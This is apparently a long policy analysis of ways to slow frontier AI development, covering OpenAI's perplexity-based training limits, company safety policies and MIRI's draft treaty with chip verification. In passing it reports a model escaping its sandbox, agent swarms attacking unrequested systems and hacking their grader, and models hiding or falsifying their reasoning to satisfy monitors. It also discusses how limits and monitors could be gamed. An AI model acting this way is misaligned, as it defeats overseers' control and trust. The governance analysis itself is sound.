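MAIM somewhat weakens the case for speed even if it never becomes a stable system. If sabotage sets a developer's training back by four months, a nine-month lead falls to five, which is too short for six months of safety work. The rival doesn't have to steal anything or improve its own model. It is also most likely to attempt sabotage when the leader seems about to win, so a longer lead may be less secure than a short one.

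### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt takes a middle position. He asks what people can usefully do with the political support they have, not whether speed or governance is the better strategy in general. Plan A is the international agreement, which would allow about ten years for safety work. Plan B relies on a government-backed American lead of one to three years, and Plan C on the leading company's own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company isn't very willing to use its lead for safety work, and much depends on a small number of employees who take the danger seriously.

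Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals are closest to Plan B, and Amodei's limit of a few years on chip controls is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate. The value of such a plan depends on how long the safety work takes. If it takes six months, Plan B leaves time to spare and Plan C may be enough. If it takes two years, Plan C fails and Plan B works only towards the upper end of its range. If it takes five years, only Plan A gives enough time. Nobody knows how long the work will take, so it makes sense to want as much time as politics allows and to prepare for having less.

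These plans can conflict, however. Chip controls and secrecy may lengthen an American lead, but they give China reasons to distrust an American offer. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Supporters of Plan B can answer that a country with a lead has more to offer and more to threaten with. That is possible, but in the 1940s the American lead made Stalin more stubborn.

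Sharing safety methods is useful under all four plans. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A careful developer could similarly publish what it learns about controlling AI, so that a rival that overtook it would have less safety work left to do. The developer would have to choose carefully what to publish, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful, and so help a rival catch up.

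## Shared limits among developers: OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

Developers could also try to end the race themselves by agreeing not to pass a certain point until they know how to control what comes after it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to define such a point. Developers had promised restraint before, but they tended to weaken their promises as competition grew.

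### Earlier promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were. Anthropic was an obvious candidate. By January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI that amounted to a "country of geniuses" might be only a year or two away, but the two companies kept competing.

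In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, under which "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. Even with those conditions, the clause makes one company's carelessness a reason for another to relax its requirements.

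Anthropic originally made a stricter promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pause. It would now delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

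This argument for speed has some merit, because a pause by the company in second place does little to hold back the company in first. But GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview after 23 days. When leads are that short, every company can honestly doubt that it is the leader, so a promise that applies only to the leader may not restrain anyone.

### The change of mind in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, and companies would have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly. These rules dealt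 mainly with the release of finished models and did not limit how fast a company could build the next one.

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduced a statement in which Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

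Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals. Days later, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although in January he had thought a slight slowdown was the most anyone could achieve.

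Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the software grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

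In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these steps.

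*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, both responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. A company in that position gains if the others stop catching up, which is a good reason to want somebody else to set the limits. But it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea, and Amodei was also asking for government involvement.

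Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that adds speed limits to the earlier ideas of testing and embedded evaluators. The limits are meant to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He also denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wrote that Anthropic sets an example that competitors copy because good practices attract staff and customers. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

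Staff at both companies were more alarmed than these essays might suggest. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

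The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is right, since internal use is also deployment.

### What perplexity measures

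In late November, Pachocki (2026) was the first to propose how to measure the speed that everyone now wanted to limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pachocki regards this training as the source of most of a model's intelligence, and the later stages as ways to harness it.

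Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.4. Take the natural logarithm of each, change the sign and average:

$$\frac{0.693 + 0.693 + 0.916}{3} \approx 0.77.$$

This is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. The perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

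OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The GPT-4 score and the projected range below come from a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The other scores come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

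| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.904 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Projected: new abilities that nobody can yet name |

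The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models that solve problems mathematicians could not. Progress was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and that OpenAI has an internal model with an even lower score. Some of this unevenness may come from how the score was measured, because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and admits that the set of test code is small.

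### What the limit would hold back

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to train a model past the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. Developers would then agree on a second limit and milestone. They would also share standards for testing such models and for attacking each other's arguments that a model is safe.

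He expected the next important abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and current methods of checking models to work less well as they did. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) also reports his warning that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these might come faster than progress in monitoring.

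But he named neither the first limit nor a date for it, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. OpenAI staff told critics that the essay wasn't meant as a specific proposal. Altman called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and connected it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had agreed to establish safety standards.

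Training methods keep improving, so a fixed cap on compute allows stronger and stronger models. A limit on perplexity also covers better methods, including any that AI discovers. Perplexity also helps forecast how strong a model will be, so a company can tell before finishing a model that it is near the limit.

Choosing the number would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AGI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which score. Pachocki conceded, according to 杨, that some of the text is unpredictable in principle and that nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining error if the best possible log-perplexity is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. An agreed step of 0.06 might therefore be a large or a small jump in ability, and the developers would find out which only after taking it.

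The milestone is even harder to define. A company can show that it has built a new monitor, but it is harder to show that a model can't deceive the monitor, particularly if models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), doubted that anyone knew, or would soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it was safe to resume. If the milestone is only that a tool exists, competition will push companies to declare the tool finished early.

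### Comparing, gaming and getting round the score

Two companies can't compare their numbers directly if their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one company splits the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 200/250, or 0.80. If the other splits it into 325, its log-perplexity is 0.62, so it appears to be well past 0.68 even though its model predicts no better. OpenAI's researchers quickly replied that this part of the problem is easy to fix by dividing by characters instead of tokens, which gives both models 0.2.

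The test material is harder to standardise. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and a public test would soon end up in training data. A neutral body could keep a secret text and run every company's model on it, but it would need the raw models from just after pretraining, which the leading companies do not share. The trend within a company's own models may be enough for that company's own promise, but not for a common limit.

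Companies normally exaggerate their models' scores, but a company cheating under this limit would try to make its model look worse than it is. Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. For instance, a company could make its model put 10% of its probability on meaningless tokens at every step. This would cut every correct token's probability to nine tenths of what it was, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A true score of 0.70 would become 0.805. The company could undo the change at any time and lose nothing. An evaluator who examined the model's predictions would notice this trick at once, but someone who received only the score would not. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage is simple, though he considered perplexity harder to game than most plausible measures.

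An honest company could get round the limit too, because much of a model's ability comes from later training, which perplexity doesn't capture. In his reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the example of GPT-4o and o1, which have practically the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI gave o1 far more reinforcement learning. Perplexity scores were also nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though few people would say that OpenAI's models didn't improve over those three years.

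Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, therefore regarded loss as an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. If companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". Mills's sources also worried that models trained this way learn to cheat for their rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards. A badly drawn limit could thus shift the race to the kind of training that people inside the companies trust least. A workable agreement would have to cover reinforcement learning, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows. It would also have to address distillation, since a company could keep its raw model within the limit and still train it on the answers of a stronger one.

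### Who would keep to it

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's essay, and offered to work on shared measures. Most such proposals get a worse response from direct competitors. He also wanted evaluators working inside the companies, which matters because, as The Rupture Brief observes, OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside body to check the scores. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had apparently given no comparable reply by then. Musk's approval of Amodei's plan in September was the closest xAI had come, but it did not commit the company to anything.

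An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would still remove some pressure, since each seems to fear the other more than anyone else. But it would slow them both relative to everyone else. Suppose the milestone takes 12 months and the nearest outsider is seven months behind, which is the top of AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag on hacking. The outsider would reach the limit in month seven and could continue past it five months before the members are allowed to. Each member would then have the excuse that OpenAI's 2025 clause allows.

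Slowing down instead of stopping only postpones this. If the members work at half speed for a year, they make six months' progress while an outsider at full speed makes twelve, which erases a six-month lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That is possible if a chip shortage slows the Chinese companies, or if their progress depends so heavily on copying American models that they slow down too, but coordination alone doesn't guarantee it.

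Some companies may restrain themselves anyway. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If that is accurate, OpenAI has already paused alone, which Anthropic, in its February policy, treated as unreasonable for any company but the leader. However, the length of the pause is unknown and nobody outside OpenAI can check it, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would pause for a year with a competitor about to overtake it.

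Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to hold back better models could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Companies run less legal risk if each adopts a limit independently, which is how Kaplan described Pachocki's idea, but a company can rewrite an independent promise when its rivals pull ahead. A law that imposed the limit would solve both problems and would also bind American companies that never wanted to join.

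Publishing scores could also make the race more dangerous. Pachocki accepted that it gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and in some models of the race, a leader takes more risks when it learns that a rival is close. Any agreement involves some of that danger, because developers can't keep to a common limit if they know nothing about each other.

A thief isn't bound by the agreement, so anyone who copies a model that stopped at the limit can keep training the copy past it. The limit also keeps the weights worth stealing for longer, because members hold their best models at the limit while they work on the milestone. Even if a member's security met Dean's standard, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six independent two-month attempts in a year would succeed.

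Research would also continue during the wait. Stein-Perlman objected that a limit on finished models lets better training methods pile up unused. If a rival stole them, he argued, it could advance suddenly, and the members would probably abandon the limit. He preferred caps on compute, which would slow the research, or a compulsory delay between building a model and deploying it. Under a compute cap, companies would run fewer experiments and so have less to steal, but the cap would be much more expensive for them than a limit that most of their present work doesn't reach.

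## A draft treaty to halt the race

Unlike a promise among companies, a treaty could bind every developer in the countries that sign it and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed proposal so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI.

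### What governments would promise

The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council. Other countries could join, and some might later get a seat on the Council, but those without one would have no vote. The Council would act only if all its members agreed. Each member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

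Every party would promise not to build or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Scher and colleagues limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
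|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Further training of a finished model | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a model | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together | 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | The chips must be at a declared, monitored site |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the ban allows, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models were above 10²⁵ operations in 2025. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 that year, so few hobbyists would break the chip limit by accident.

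Since a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve, the draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. But applied work is hard to separate from general research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how governments could check such a ban, does not settle where the boundary lies.

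A government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. It can also request a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. If the Council approves, the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But Council decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory or a finding that they had broken the rules. Baruch tried to abolish a similar veto in 1946.

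Between the two great powers, enforcement would therefore depend on their own intelligence services and on Article XII, which lets a single party take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as sanctions. It must state publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone.

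The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. A country could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other countries could still take Protective Actions against it.

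### Finding the chips

Verification under the draft treaty would start with owners reporting every group of more than 16 H100 chips. Officials would compare these reports with the sales records of chip and server makers, and inspectors would then visit the sites. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days.

New chips are the easier part of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined where enforcement would break down in a paper titled *How to Catch a GPU*. They think governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory they use, and another makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

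Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's records, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft gives governments 120 days to register all covered clusters and move them to declared sites, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest. The appendix projects that governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so most of the world's compute would come under monitoring quickly, but some would miss the legal deadline.

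### Watching large data centres

Governments can use satellite images to look for undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for a building of 2,000 square metres. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was one small study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

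A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Small data centres are also hard to spot in electricity records, because they use no more power than many ordinary businesses. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

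### Checking what the chips do

At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the declared sites, helped by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Slower cables could also help because, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. A slow network therefore largely prevents training but still allows models to run.

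*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes a more automatic method. Devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the chips. The record contains trade secrets, so it stays with the chips' owner. The foreign inspectors get only a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Later they pick records at random, and computers in a sealed environment rerun the recorded work and report whether it was allowed.

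Random checks are effective if a cheat has to break the rules many times. Suppose 1% of the recorded jobs are illicit and a check always recognises one. The chance that 300 checks find at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A record that fails to match may result from a software bug or a faulty chip rather than cheating, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to tell the difference. The system also needs guards and physical inspections, since nobody can yet make hardware that a skilled state can't tamper with.

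The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments might need about a year to install measures of this kind. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that get around them, unless AI was rapidly speeding up research. The exception for AI-accelerated research matters more now than it did in 2025.

### Spies and whistleblowers

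Inspectors can only check the sites they know about. The United States and China would continue to spy on each other, and the Technical Body would share everything it learned with both. The parties would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Informants may be the best way to find a small research project that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview many of these people and keep track of where they work. The draft also offers whistleblowers anonymous channels, and asylum for them and their families. That may work for people who can leave their country, but probably few of those who can't would trust the government they had just exposed to protect them.

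### What is ready in 2026

Some verification tools would work today, but several of the most convenient ones are still being researched. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers a tool that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Existing technology is enough for this, but export officials don't yet use it. The paper suggests that export controls would be a good trial for methods a wider agreement might need later.

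| Task | Usable now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, factory monitoring, visits | Tracing the last million or so |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images, spying, informants | Reliably finding sites below about 10,000 H100s |
| Checking how chips are used | Resident inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Network recording and reruns on a large scale, tamper-resistant controls inside chips |
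| Checking research | Interviews, informants | A dependable test for banned work |

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought good controls inside chips were two to five years away. So a treaty signed soon would rely mainly on people, an approach that is slower and more intrusive but doesn't require new technology.

### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a government hides some chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. If it has N chips and wants a total of C operations, the training takes

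$$t = \frac{C}{4 \times 10^{14} \times N} \text{ seconds}.$$

Ten thousand chips reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The same formula gives the other times:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

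Scher and colleagues' own estimates are about two and a half times faster because they assume less precise arithmetic. They calculate that sixteen chips need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The 16-chip limit works on either assumption, since few cheats would wait that long for a model weaker than those of 2025. But a government might be able to hide ten thousand chips, and they could finish a banned training run within the five days allowed for an explanation. Nobody could count on catching such a run in progress, so enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ depends on finding the chips before it starts.

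Inspectors at declared sites could enforce either limit, but a ban at 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to enforce against a hidden site. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that limit, which would give inspectors more time to find it. In a year, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, far above the lower limit that Scher and colleagues chose. They chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they wanted a safety margin.

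Better algorithms shrink these times. Scher and colleagues cite research in which the operations needed for a given ability fell threefold each year. At that rate, after y years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what once took 10²⁴ × 3^y. It is worth 10²⁶ after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years},$$

and the hidden site then does in three days what used to take 290. The true rate may be much higher. A post on the blog of MIRI's governance team suggests that the compute needed to catch up with an existing ability might fall 60-fold a year, in which case the same change takes less than 14 months.

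The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it can't undo progress made before the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues based their limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. If methods have improved threefold a year since August 2025, then by December 2026 the training limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 2.3 × 10²³ operations to stop models of the same ability, and the 16-chip limit to about four. The Technical Body can lower these numbers, but each reduction brings more owners under the rules and makes hidden chips harder to find.

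A cheat could also spread its chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and train one model over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concluded that this was feasible under the original wording, although already illegal. MIRI therefore added the memory limit in April, since the chips at each site have to hold all or much of the model. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many sites. The cheat would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so somebody would probably reveal the scheme.

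### A stolen model under the treaty

The draft does little to prevent a thief from copying the weights of a leading model finished before the agreement began. It provides for security standards at monitored sites, but none of its fifteen articles is mainly about guarding weights. The Technical Body can also ask for copies of models trained under its supervision, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

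The draft is more useful against someone who wants to run a stolen model. A thief with more than 16 H100s would have to declare or hide them. The memory limit also helps, although MIRI added it for another reason. A five-terabyte model needs at least 63 H100s to hold its weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, a thief could round them to four bits and shrink the model to 1.25 terabytes. It would then just fit within the 1.28-terabyte limit, but there would be very little memory left to run it, and it would probably lose some ability. A smaller model would fit easily.

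Inside a declared site, inspectors look mainly for banned training, and running an existing model is allowed, so they would have no reason to ask whose model it was. Cankaya's paper gives the example of a stricter rule requiring developers to register every model before anyone uses it. With that rule and a working way to check compliance, inspectors could recognise a stolen copy.

The thief could also strip out the safeguards. The draft treaty requires no approval for further training below 10²² operations and bans it only above 10²³. Sixteen chips can perform 10²² operations in 18 days, and removing a model's refusals usually takes far fewer. Substantially improving the model would take more than 10²³, but the ban would stop the thief only if somebody found the chips.

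In the first section's calculation, the draft treaty could add many years to L, the careful developer's lead. It would lengthen A, the time a thief needs to get a stolen copy running, only if the thief needs a large cluster and can't hide one.

Scher and colleagues concede that if a model is already dangerous to run, governments must control running as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspection. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable of advancing superintelligence research by themselves. That is harder to believe after Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors and the reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their unreleased models. A treaty signed now would have to cover the running of the strongest existing models from the first day, because otherwise a stolen copy could do the research that the treaty forbids people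 to do.

### Objections to a global halt

**A major power might defect.** The draft lets countries keep their data centres so that people can go on using AI. If a government with a million H100s at declared sites expelled the inspectors, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days. The year's notice would do little to stop a government willing to expel inspectors.

Scher and colleagues describe stronger options. Each side could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, though this would create a military weakness and a tempting target for hackers. The parties could instead put their data centres in third countries, or destroy the chips and the factories that make them, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft leaves these options out to make agreement easier, but without them the other parties would have only weeks to respond to a defection.

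**A state might run a secret project.** A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's paper, objected that no system for checking chips works if governments can build data centres the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the solutions more political than technical. The best reply is that a secret project needs chips, electricity, builders and researchers, and a mistake with any of them could expose it. This argument is fairly convincing for 100,000 chips but much less so for 10,000, and it gets weaker each year if algorithms keep improving.

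**The world would lose whatever benefits more capable general models would have brought**, though people could keep today's models and build specialised ones for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand can reasonably disagree, particularly about a halt that lasts for decades.

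They also expect the research ban to do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic, because the ban covers advances in making AI chips, and some of the same processes also produce phone chips.

**The enforcers would gain too much power.** Two governments would decide which chips the world could make and what research it could do. They could amend the agreement without the other parties' consent, and member countries would not supply AI chips to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligent system. If they are right, this is a strong argument for some agreement, but not for denying the other parties a vote.

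**Enforcement could start a war.** The draft cites the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent for military action. Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from those strikes about what would happen if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre. The parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine either power keeping that promise. The evidence for a strike might also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

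Scher and colleagues reply that governments afraid of superintelligence might attack even without the agreement, as supporters of deterrence by sabotage also expect, and that the agreement gives them inspections and sanctions to try first. This is a good argument for the inspections, but the case for authorising strikes in the text is weaker. Clear threats may deter a small country, but they could make an agreement between nuclear powers harder to sign.

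**Developers might rush when the pause ends.** Chip factories would still be running, and some research would continue despite the ban. Suppose methods improve by only 30% a year and the world's stock of AI chips triples over a ten-year halt. A training run of the same length would then be worth

$$1.3^{10} \times 3 \approx 41$$

times as much as before. If the agreement collapsed suddenly, every developer could take that step at once, with no more trust between them than when they stopped.

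The draft lets the Council cap chip production, which would reduce the jump. Governments could also end the halt gradually, raising the limits in small steps and testing the models at each one. An orderly end might therefore be safer than the present race, but a collapse could be more dangerous. The outcome would also depend on whether researchers had used the time well, which the ban makes harder by keeping them from studying stronger models.

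### Licences or a joint project

Some proposals would let development continue under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten list two, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, that would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations and ban it only above 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the higher threshold, so the ban would be far easier to enforce. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, similarly argue for constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit.

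Licensing preserves more of the benefits and requires less of governments. But the regulator has to know which models are safe, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can tell. Licensing would still stop developers that skip known precautions, but it wouldn't protect against a danger that the shared safety standards had missed.

Countries could instead build advanced AI together in a joint international project. They would pool chips and researchers under common oversight, share the results, and forbid competing projects. No country would then have to fear that another was about to win, and the project could pause for safety work without losing a race. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 similarly proposed giving dangerous atomic work to one international authority.

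A joint project would still need most of the treaty's verification, because its members would have to find any rival project that one of them was hiding. It would also keep the most valuable weights in one place, where staff from several countries had access to them. The members would have to agree on who controlled the finished system, which may be harder than agreeing not to build it. If the safety problem is as difficult as Scher and colleagues believe, the members of a joint project would reach the danger together. Their plan ends with something similar, but only after the halt has given researchers time to solve that problem.

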